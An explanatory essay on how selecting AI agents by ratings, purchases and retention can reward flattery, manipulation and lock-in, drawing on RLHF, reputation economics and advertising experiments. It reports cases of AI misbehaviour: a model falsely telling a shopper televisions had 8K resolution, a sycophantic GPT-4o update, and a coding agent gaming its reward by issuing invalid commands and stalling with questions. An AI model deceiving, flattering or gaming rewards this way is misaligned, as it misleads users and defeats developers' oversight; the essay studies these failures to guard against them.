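# Selecting AI agents by customer and user feedback without rewarding manipulation, flattery and lock-in

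## How the people an agent deals with come to select it

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to other software, that carries out tasks for people, such as recommending products, writing code, booking flights and giving advice. Developers mostly improve agents using test sets and the judgements of paid staff. Increasingly, they also keep the versions that customers and users rate well, buy from and come back to. This is appealing because customers know what they wanted, but an agent can earn a good rating, a sale or a return visit without having done the person any good.

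A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's AI assistant which of three sets has it. None does, but the assistant says that two do, and the shopper, pleased, rates the conversation before the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this false answer from a small language model trained on end-of-conversation ratings from simulated shoppers.

The agent's counterparty is the person, firm or other agent whose response decides how the agent fares, here the shopper. The feedback signal is the response that someone records and uses, here a rating. Selection is any process that makes some agents, or some behaviours of an agent, more common because of how they scored.

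### Training, launches and markets

Selection works most directly in training, when the developer records how users react and adjusts the agent to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for Composer, the company's coding agent. In about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against test suites and releases the new version. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and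 dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Most training does not yet work this way. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant approach as offline, in which developers collect annotations or build simulated tasks and make no use of what happens after release. But the technical obstacles are shrinking. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) needs no ratings. It compares a model's reply with what the model would have done if it had already seen the user's next message, so people can shape a model by continuing to talk to it.

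Developers select again when they decide what to release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries a promising model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 it launched an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the users who had tried it liked it, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. Within days the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one such decision reaches many people at once.

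Meta has found a way to predict how users will react to a new version of its chatbot before releasing it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates how likely a chatbot reply is to receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They scored ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in A/B tests. Meta could use these scores to block a release before any user had seen it. Han and colleagues advise doing so only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the score mainly reflects a positive tone.

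Markets select agents without anyone computing a reward, because customers renew or cancel and firms keep and copy whatever sells. User feedback and retention are somewhat related. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the correlation may partly reflect that people who already like chatbots both give hearts and come back.

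### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard technique for using human judgements to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of such choices.
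2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model and β sets the price of drifting.

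In the last step no person looks at the answers. The algorithm optimizes for predicted approval, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a proxy objective because it at best correlates with what users need. If the developer optimizes for it too hard, the answers first serve users better and then worse, while the score keeps rising. Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues that shows the start of this. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the two to guide the training. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains in that reward model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

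Reward hacking means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measurement, and it need not involve fooling anyone. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At Meta, a model trained too heavily to maximize predicted heart reactions began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!".

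### Users in place of annotators

In the original form of RLHF, paid annotators choose between answers using written guidelines. Han and colleagues object that this captures the researchers' idea of a good answer, while real users have goals and values that the guidelines miss. The objection has force because users, unlike annotators, have their own reasons for asking and must live with the answer.

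Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that user feedback also costs the provider nothing, that satisfied users bring in business, and that such feedback could produce agents that adapt to each person. But a user's reaction is less informative than a comparison. Users normally react to a single answer instead of choosing between two, so the reward model has to estimate the probability of a reaction. Only about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the goodbye. Users seldom rewarded a refusal, even a justified one. Meta tried to filter that bias out of the data with little success, so it relied on a separate safety score instead.

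Users have a stake in the result, which makes them well informed about what they want but also biased. Someone who has just finished writing a novel, for example, hopes to hear that it is good. Williams and colleagues give other reasons why users reward the wrong thing: they react before the harm shows, they do not see everything the agent did, and a few may want to teach it bad behaviour.

An agent also generally knows more about a user than about an annotator. A model in training generally has no information about the annotator who will assess it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Users describe their own circumstances in conversation, and many chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations. Carroll concludes in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same research, that any such memory lets a model exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Annotators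 can miss errors too, and the difference shrinks when they hold long conversations with the model themselves, but user feedback still looks easier to game.

### Genuine value and the ways around it

To tell whether a signal has gone wrong, one needs to compare it with genuine value. Genuine value is how much better off the counterparty is by their own standards, judged with knowledge of how things turned out. The buyer's standards apply even if they want a television that the agent's designer thinks absurd. Value differs from satisfaction because it takes the outcome into account. Liang and colleagues, for example, score a purchase that fails the shopper's requirement at minus one, below the zero for buying nothing, even if the shopper was happy when they bought it. An agent that talks to someone every day may change that person's standards, and the definition does not settle whether the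 old or the new ones should count.

An agent can win selection without providing value by flattery, by manipulation or through lock-in.

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is agreeing with or praising someone because it pleases them, whether or not it is warranted. Praise is flattery if worse work would have received the same praise. Sycophancy can also take more harmful forms than compliments. OpenAI reported that its withdrawn update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

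Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them relevant true information or sound reasons. An assistant that points out a cheaper television with the same panel is trying to change the buyer's mind by legitimate means, while one that lies about the resolution is manipulating the buyer. Many cases fall between these two. For example, in one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, an agent whose booking tool had failed began asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

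Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes accounts of it as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery and as pressure, along with the view that no definition will fit all the cases. Every definition has counterexamples. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but plain to see, so manipulation need not be hidden. Graphic warnings about smoking work on the emotions, yet few people would call them manipulative. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation consists of deception or of playing on a supposed weakness, which is close to the working definition given here. Such an either-or definition does not explain what its two halves have in common.

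That drawback seems acceptable to someone who has to judge a selection process. A bigger problem is that many accounts of manipulation require an intention, and it is unclear whether a trained model has any. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account is easier to apply. It defines manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method gives them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Training on approval inherently comes close to this, because the reward is the same whether or not the approval is based on a reason.

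Lock-in means that people stay with an agent because leaving is expensive or difficult, not because the agent is worth keeping. For example, years of a firm's records may be in a format that only its current agent can read. Some obstacles are deliberate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for making an action harder than it needs to be so that fewer people take it. Other obstacles arise innocently. An assistant that has learned a user's habits is hard to give up partly because it has become more useful, so difficulty in switching does not by itself prove lock-in.

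These failures distort different signals. Flattery mostly inflates ratings, while manipulation can raise both ratings and sales. Under lock-in, customers may keep renewing even though they rate the agent poorly, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by measuring behaviour instead of stated opinions.

### What the counterparty is able to see

How long a failure can survive depends on when, if ever, the counterparty learns about quality. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Darby and Karni, added credence goods, whose quality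 the buyer may never learn. In car repair, the classic example, the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

A television's resolution should be a search quality, since the manufacturer publishes it. But for a shopper who asks an agent instead of reading the specification, it becomes an experience quality, which they can judge only once the television is installed. If they rate the agent immediately, before they have seen the television, resolution is effectively a credence quality. Agents can move goods along Nelson's scale in this way whenever people stop checking for themselves.

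Much of what people now ask agents for is close to a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it: medical and financial advice, legal drafting, code that the client cannot read. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites some evidence of what happens when human experts sell such services. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. A US Department of Transportation survey classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary. Many of those patients and drivers were presumably satisfied with the service.

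Markets can still keep experts honest without better ratings. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts commit to prices that keep them honest if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper to have one expert both diagnose and treat, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one.

Selection could favour agents that flatter, mislead or trap the people they deal with. Jackson and colleagues are hopeful about coding, where they argue that real users with work to finish are less forgiving than a simulated test, so every attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. That is plausible where users notice, but one of their own examples fits the argument badly. Composer had begun to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it incurred no penalty for code it did not write, and Cursor found this out through its own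 monitoring.

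## When repeat dealing is enough to keep an agent honest

Cursor's hope that programmers will catch a coding agent's tricks is a version of an old argument in economics. A seller who cheats a customer gains once but loses that customer's later purchases, so a seller who wants repeat business has a reason to be honest. If this holds for AI agents, a designer can rely on customers to keep them honest, because agents that mislead their customers will lose business and disappear. Whether it holds in a given case depends on a few quantities that the designer can estimate, at least roughly.

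### What a cheat stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of lost business is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers place no value on honesty, and that buyers tell one another everything at no cost. A firm that deceives one customer with poor goods therefore loses all its future sales of good ones.

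Even under these conditions, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because they have no profit on future sales to lose. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for quality they cannot check in advance, so no firm supplies it.

Honesty is more profitable than cheating only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits exceed the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to protection money that customers pay. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high-quality products must sell above cost, and added that the premium repays sellers for what they invested in their reputation.

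A price premium attracts rivals, but they cannot undercut it, because customers take a lower price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, and this spending serves as collateral. A well-known company that puts its name on an agent has a lot of this collateral at stake, while an anonymous developer on an agent marketplace has almost none.

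### The condition

Klein and Leffler's buyers all find out at once. Real customers may take years or never find out, so the calculation needs a probability.

Suppose an honest agent earns its owner a margin m from a customer each period, say a month. A manipulative agent earns m + g each period until the customer leaves, where g is the extra it gets by, for example, talking the customer into things they do not need. The customer leaves with probability q each period. A dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

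The honest agent's earnings from the customer are worth

m + δm + δ²m + … = m / (1 − δ).

The manipulative agent still has the customer after one period with probability 1 − q, after two with probability (1 − q)², and so on. Its earnings are worth

(m + g) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out gives m(1 − δ + δq) ≥ (m + g)(1 − δ), and after cancelling m(1 − δ) on both sides, one is left with

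g/m ≤ δq / (1 − δ).

The left side is the temptation, measured against the normal margin. The right side is the threshold above which cheating pays.

The probability q is the chance that the customer notices the harm multiplied by the chance that a customer who notices will leave. With δ = 0.95, the fraction δ/(1 − δ) is 19, and the threshold is 19 times q:

| Chance of noticing | Chance of leaving after noticing | q | Honesty pays if g/m is at most |
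|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |

In the first row, cheating would have to nearly double the agent's margin to be profitable. A 10% increase is enough if harm becomes ten times harder to notice, or if customers notice it as often as before but find it ten times harder to leave. An owner therefore cannot tell from earnings alone whether an agent's customers need better information or an easier way to leave.

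Klein and Leffler define a period as the time until the customer buys again, and conclude that cheating is a smaller problem when that time is short. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ/(1 − δ) is about 2 for a shopper who buys a television every eight years and more than 1,000 for one who orders groceries every week. If q is 0.05 at each purchase, the television seller's threshold is about 0.1 and the grocer's is over 50. So an agent that does someone's weekly shopping has much more reason to be honest than one that helps them choose a television, even if both customers are equally observant.

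Honest agents lose customers too, because people move, change jobs or stop needing the service. If an honest agent loses a share h of its customers per period and a manipulative one a share k, the condition becomes

g/m ≤ δ(k − h) / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

With h at 0.10 and k at 0.15, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.33, because many customers would leave before the honest agent could profit from their loyalty. If k is smaller than h, the right side is negative and honesty is unprofitable at any margin. The argument from repeat dealing assumes that people tend to leave an agent that treats them badly. Flattery could easily make k smaller than h, because some people may stay longer with an agent that tells them what they like to hear.

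### How long the selector has to wait

This calculation matters even if nobody at the company does it. If a developer compares versions of an agent and keeps whichever earns more, it will reach the same result, but only if the comparison runs long enough for customers to leave.

If g is half of m, q is 0.05 a week and δ is 0.95, honesty pays, because g/m is 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.95. Yet after two weeks the manipulative version of the agent has earned 46% more from the same group of customers, and the honest version's undiscounted total does not overtake it until week 19. A developer who chooses by earnings after two weeks will select the manipulative version, even though the honest one would have been more profitable over time.

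Shapiro (1982) showed in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works only imperfectly, even when sellers plan ahead, because it rewards good quality after a delay. But customers don't have to be perfect judges for reputation to favor better firms. In *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson 1983), buyers can judge quality only roughly even after using the product, yet better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more.

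Klein and Leffler mention several complications that weaken the discipline, and AI agents are exposed to most of them:

- New customers who have not heard about past cheating, and old ones who forget, make cheating more profitable. A fast-growing product has many newcomers. On the other hand, a firm that expects to grow has more future business to lose, so growth cuts both ways.
- The argument assumes that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Renaming an agent costs very little.
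- If customers cannot tell whose product they bought, the whole industry bears the loss. This could happen when one agent hands a task to several others and the customer sees only the final result.
- If everyone knows which sale will be the last, the seller has no reason to be honest in it. Buyers then expect cheating in the last period, which makes the one before it effectively the last, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end date avoids this. A version of an agent with an announced retirement date has a known last period, but its developer usually hopes to sell the next version to the same people.

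### Evidence from advertising

Experiments with advertising show how much patience matters in practice. A website that shows more ads earns more from each visit but makes the visit worse, and its owner learns only later whether people put up with this. Advertising is not in itself manipulation, and people can see or hear it, so they should notice a worse visit more easily than an agent that quietly misleads them.

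Google provides the best evidence that taking a long view can favour users. It tested whether people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads altogether. This was hard to measure because the immediate effect of showing more ads is much larger than the slow change in people's habits. To separate the two effects, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*) showed altered ads to a fixed group of users, identified by browser cookies, usually for about three months. They then showed this group and a control group the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned.

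To track the learning over time, the researchers also drew a fresh group each day from users who normally saw the ordinary ads. They showed this group the altered ads for that day only and compared its clicks with those of the long-exposed group. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute these changes in *Focus on the Long-Term* to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this benefited both users and the business.

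Google's users could punish bad ads without leaving Google. They only had to stop clicking, which takes no effort and directly reduces what the ads earn. The chance in the condition that a user acts on what they have noticed was therefore close to one. Few relationships with an agent offer such an easy way to respond.

Listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, had fewer options because they could not look away from an audio ad. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered 34.4 million listeners. Pandora assigned 1% of its listeners to each of nine advertising schedules and another 10% to a control group. The nine schedules combined three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Each listener kept the same schedule for 21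 months. In practice, the group on the heaviest schedule heard 84% more ads per hour than the group on the lightest.

Each additional ad per hour reduced listening time in the final month by 2.1%. Most of the drop came from people listening on fewer days or quitting Pandora, and much less from shorter sessions. The effect took 12 to 15 months to develop fully. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end, so an experiment of a month or two would have understated the damage by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which listening again took more than a year to settle.

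Even at three times the size, the reaction was small. In the final month, the group with the heaviest ad schedule listened about 4.5% less than the group with the lightest, but with 84% more ads per hour, it still heard roughly three quarters more in total. Pandora did not allow the researchers to publish a cost-benefit analysis, but unless advertisers paid far less per ad when there were more ads, the lost listening alone seems unlikely to have made fewer ads more profitable.

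Each additional ad per hour also raised the chance that a listener bought Pandora's ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points, and the chance that they stopped listening altogether by 0.34 points. Selecting ad schedules by subscriptions sold would have favored the schedule that made the free service worst.

Pandora could not have learned all this from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues tried several standard statistical methods on the control group alone, and most of them greatly exaggerated the effect of ads on listening time. Some even suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions. One reason was that Pandora limited how often a person could hear the same ad, so people who listened for many hours ran out of ads, which made it look as if fewer ads had led to more listening. A company that wants to know whether its agent drives people away has to assign customers to groups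 at random and keep them in those groups, instead of comparing loyal customers with lost ones.

### When users barely react

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied an Android app store with over 70% of its market. For 66 days they showed more than five million users between one and six ads above the search results. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%. But users who saw more ads installed up to 5% fewer apps and were up to 2.2% less active. They also searched up to 3% more, presumably because they had trouble finding what they wanted.

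The condition derived above is too optimistic for a case like this because it assumes that a manipulative agent keeps losing customers at the same rate forever. On Pandora the losses levelled off, as one would expect if the people who minded the ads most left and the rest got used to them. If the loss is a one-off share L of customers, and one ignores the time it takes to occur, honesty is at least as profitable as manipulation only if L is at least g/(m + g). For the app store's gain of 43%, that threshold is 30%, so it would have had to lose 30% of its business before the extra ads stopped paying for themselves. Activity among users who saw four or more ads was still declining when the experiment ended, so the final loss may exceed 2.2%, but that figure is far below 30%.

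In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 American Facebook users a browser extension, which hid 82% of the ads for one group. That group spent only 6% more time on the site, and the effect did not grow over 19 weeks. Ads also had little influence on how much time people spent on rival platforms. Hiding the ads did not change how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook for four weeks, which suggests that the ads did not bother them much. The weak reaction would show that users fail to discipline the platform only if the ads had done them real harm, so it may not mean that they have nowhere else to go.

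*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that a change that looks good in a short test seldom turns out to be bad in the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

That is good news for most product changes, but less so for the ones that matter here. Two months is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took. The experts named three exceptions where reversals are more common, which are changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to extract money from online game players, and some pricing experiments. The first two are much like what an agent does when it takes advantage of people. For example, when Microsoft's search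 engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people at first put more effort into their searches, and only gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Feeds that rank posts by engagement have produced similar reversals. Since most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, companies will usually decide before such a reversal shows up.

### Why rivals may not expose a cheat

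So far the customer has had to discover the problem alone. Competitors may not help, even though an honest firm could advertise that the others are cheating. In 2006 the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

Their model concerns products with an expensive extra that some buyers overlook, such as printer ink or a hotel minibar. Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 a night, and half the guests run up $40 in unexpected charges that cost the hotel nothing to provide. The hotel earns an average of $20 per guest from these charges, so competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80. The other half know about the charges and avoid them by going to, say, $5 worth of trouble to buy drinks elsewhere.

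Now an honest hotel opens, charges $100 with no hidden extras and explains to everyone how its rivals make their money. Guests who learn this still stay at a rival, where they pay $80 and buy their drinks elsewhere, for a total of $85. The honest hotel has spent money educating its rivals' customers and gained nothing. The other hotels will not educate guests either, because they profit from guests who pay for the extras and lose money on those who avoid them. Hidden charges can therefore survive even with many competitors and no barriers to entry.

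The same could happen with agents that are free or cheap because they earn hidden commissions on what some users buy. Users who know about the commissions can take the free advice and buy elsewhere, benefiting at the expense of those who don't, so an honest agent that charges a fee has trouble attracting them. The model applies only if people can avoid the extra and still get the cheap basic product. If the harm is in the advice itself, users who learn about it have a reason to switch to an honest rival.

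### Ratings that stop carrying information

Online ratings are supposed to give strangers the perfect word of mouth that Klein and Leffler assumed. They work well enough for strangers to trade, but they tend to lose their usefulness for distinguishing good sellers from mediocre ones.

One reason is that people do not like to hurt the person they rate. *Reputation Inflation*, by Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, examines a large online marketplace for freelance work, where the share of jobs that ended with a perfect public rating rose from about a third to about 85% within a decade. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a freelancer can lose work over a four-star rating, so employers feel even more pressure to give five. Employers' private assessments did not improve as much, so much of the rise did not reflect better work.

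Dissatisfied customers may also leave without complaining. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, a 2015 paper about eBay, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the median seller had 100% positive feedback. Many buyers who had a bad experience left no rating and then bought less on eBay, including from other sellers. The bad seller therefore bore only a small part of the loss, as in Klein and Leffler's case of buyers who cannot tell firms apart. Nosko and Tadelis got a more useful score by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of their sales, so that unrated sales lowered the score. In an experiment where eBay gave sellers with better scores more prominence, buyers were more likely to return.

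Sellers can also buy ratings. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The fake reviews raised ratings briefly and had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that the fake reviews were mostly for poor products. By then many people had already bought the product, and a seller who can start again with a new listing loses little from the bad ratings.

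### A checklist for a given setting

The following questions can help someone decide whether to rely on repeat dealing. A bad answer to any of the first four usually rules it out.

1. How much does the agent's owner earn from a customer who stays? If people use the agent once, or if it sells at cost, there is no future profit to protect.
2. How much more could the agent earn by misleading people? This depends on the largest single decision it influences as well as on the average one. An agent that orders groceries honestly for years can still make cheating worthwhile with one mortgage recommendation.
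3. How often do customers notice harm? To find out, have experts check a random sample of the agent's work, pick out the cases in which it did harm, and count how many of those customers had noticed. For medical, legal or financial advice the number may be close to zero.
4. How many of those who notice leave? Compare them with similar customers who had no problem. A small difference may mean that leaving is difficult, or that people never get round to cancelling a subscription.
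5. Does the loss fall on whoever is responsible? It may not if the agent can reappear under a new name, or if customers blame the platform it runs on.
6. Does the comparison run long enough? Use the estimates of g, m and q to calculate when an honest version would overtake a manipulative one, and compare that date with the date of the decision. If the test has to end sooner, keep a randomly chosen group of customers on the old version after the launch.
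7. Would an honest competitor gain by exposing the problem? If informed customers would rather exploit the hidden charge than switch, competition will not help.
8. Do the ratings still separate good agents from bad ones, and what would it cost to fake them? If almost every agent has a top score, new customers learn little from it.
9. Does honesty still pay under pessimistic assumptions? Divide the estimated chance of noticing by ten, since it is the hardest number to get right, and calculate the threshold again. Then check the one-off version as well, in which the business has to lose a share g/(m + g) of its customers. If cheating pays in either calculation, the designer needs other safeguards.

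## Choosing which feedback to use and when to ask for it

Even where honest agents do better in the long run, few developers can wait long enough to see it, so they need an earlier signal that separates good agents from bad ones. Waiting usually helps because people find out how things turned out, but agents can inflate later signals too.

### Five signals compared

| Signal | What the counterparty knows at that moment | Delay | Cheapest way to raise it without adding value |
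|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | What the agent said and how pleasant it was | None | Praise people and promise good results |
| Purchase | The price, and the product as the agent described it | Minutes to days | Exaggerate the benefits and leave out the drawbacks |
| Return visit | How the last visit felt, and any results since then | Days to weeks | Send reminders, leave tasks unfinished, flatter |
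| Renewal | Months of results, as far as the customer can see them | A month to a year | Make it hard to cancel or to take one's data elsewhere |
| Later survey | The outcome, if it has become visible | As long as the outcome takes | Survey only people who are likely to be pleased |

Buyers risk money when they purchase a product, but they decide before using it, so a purchase depends on the agent's description just as much as a rating does.

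Immediate ratings are least informative when the result depends on what the person does next. For example, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. A rating given at the end of the conversation comes too early to reflect whether the advice was good.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some people who had sent messages written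 by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could mostly see only the potential for harm, and some users may sincerely want someone else to decide for them. Still, a thumbs-up given before the user sends the message cannot reflect later regret.

Return visits have a similar weakness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. This seems to be because people felt understood, not because they became more certain. The effect is small, and the study measured how inclined people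 were to ask for advice, not how often they came back.

A later survey is the only one of the five signals in which users report the outcome directly, but those who answer may not represent everyone who used the agent. People who have had a bad experience often leave without complaining, as eBay's disappointed buyers did. A survey of current customers misses them, so it should go to a random sample of everyone who used the agent, including those who have left. The developer, not the agent, should choose the sample and ask the questions.

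### What selection does to an inflated signal

A simple model shows how much damage a poor signal does. Suppose the signal S that a developer records for each agent is

S = V + B,

where V is the agent's value to its customers and B is its influence, meaning everything it does that raises the signal without adding value. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Value has a standard deviation of 1 and influence one of 2, so agents differ more in how well they please people than in how much they help them. The developer tests 100 agents and keeps the one with the highest signal.

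The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer could observe value directly, the winner would therefore have an expected value of 2.51. When the developer observes only the signal, the expected value is

2.51 × (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between value and influence across the agents. The numerator is the covariance between value and the signal, and the square root is the signal's standard deviation.

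| Correlation ρ between value and influence | Winner's expected value | Winner's expected influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| −0.3 | 0.51 | 4.37 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 4.34 |
| −0.6 | −0.31 | 4.35 |

If value and influence are independent, the developer loses more than half of the possible gain but still gets a better agent than average. If their correlation is −0.5, the gain is zero. Below −0.5, the developer would do better to pick an agent at random, and testing more agents makes the result worse. Increasing the number of agents to 10,000 raises the winner's expected value from 1.12 to 1.72 if the correlation is zero, but lowers it from −0.31 to −0.48 if the correlation is −0.6.

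A negative correlation is likely whenever the same behaviour both pleases and hurts people. For example, the false claim about the television's resolution raised the shopper's rating and caused the bad purchase. The correlation can also become negative if agents have limited time with each person, because those that spend it on charm have less left for the task.

In general, selection does harm when ρ, the correlation between value and influence, is below −σ_V/σ_B, where σ_V and σ_B are the standard deviations of value and influence. A correlation cannot be lower than −1, so selection cannot do harm on average in this model if agents differ less in influence than in value. A developer can therefore use an imperfect signal, as long as agents' influence on it varies less than their value does.

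Collecting more ratings does not help with this, because averaging removes random differences between customers but not an agent's influence, which affects all of its ratings. Suppose individual responses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, and value and influence are independent. Selecting the winner from a thousand immediate ratings per agent gives an expected value of 1.11, and a million ratings per agent would raise it only to 1.12. A later survey that is free of influence gives 1.77 with 100 responses per agent. So asking at the right time may well be better even if it yields a tenth as many responses.

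To find out which case applies, a developer can measure the value of a sample of agents, by tracing outcomes or asking experts, and check whether those with stronger feedback signals are more or less valuable. This result holds only for the sampled agents. Training keeps producing new behaviour, including new ways of pleasing people, so the developer has to repeat the check after each round of training.

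### Student ratings and later learning

Many American universities use student ratings in deciding on promotion and tenure. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared such ratings with what students went on to learn at the US Air Force Academy, where conditions are unusually good for this comparison. The academy assigns students to professors at random, and everyone who teaches a course uses the same syllabus and exam. Each mathematics professor marks one exam question for all students, so none can favour their own classes. Students must then take further courses that build on the first, however badly they did in it.

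Carrell and West estimated how much each professor of introductory calculus improved students' results, both in that course and in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Professors whom students rated higher tended to produce better results in the introductory course (rank correlation 0.36) but worse results in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-highest ratings. Even when students rated how much they had learned, professors with higher ratings tended to produce worse results later.

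With a correlation of that size, the top-rated of 100 professors would be about 0.8 standard deviations below average at preparing students for later courses. The harm to each student would be small, because a professor who is one standard deviation better raises students' later results by only 5% of a standard deviation.

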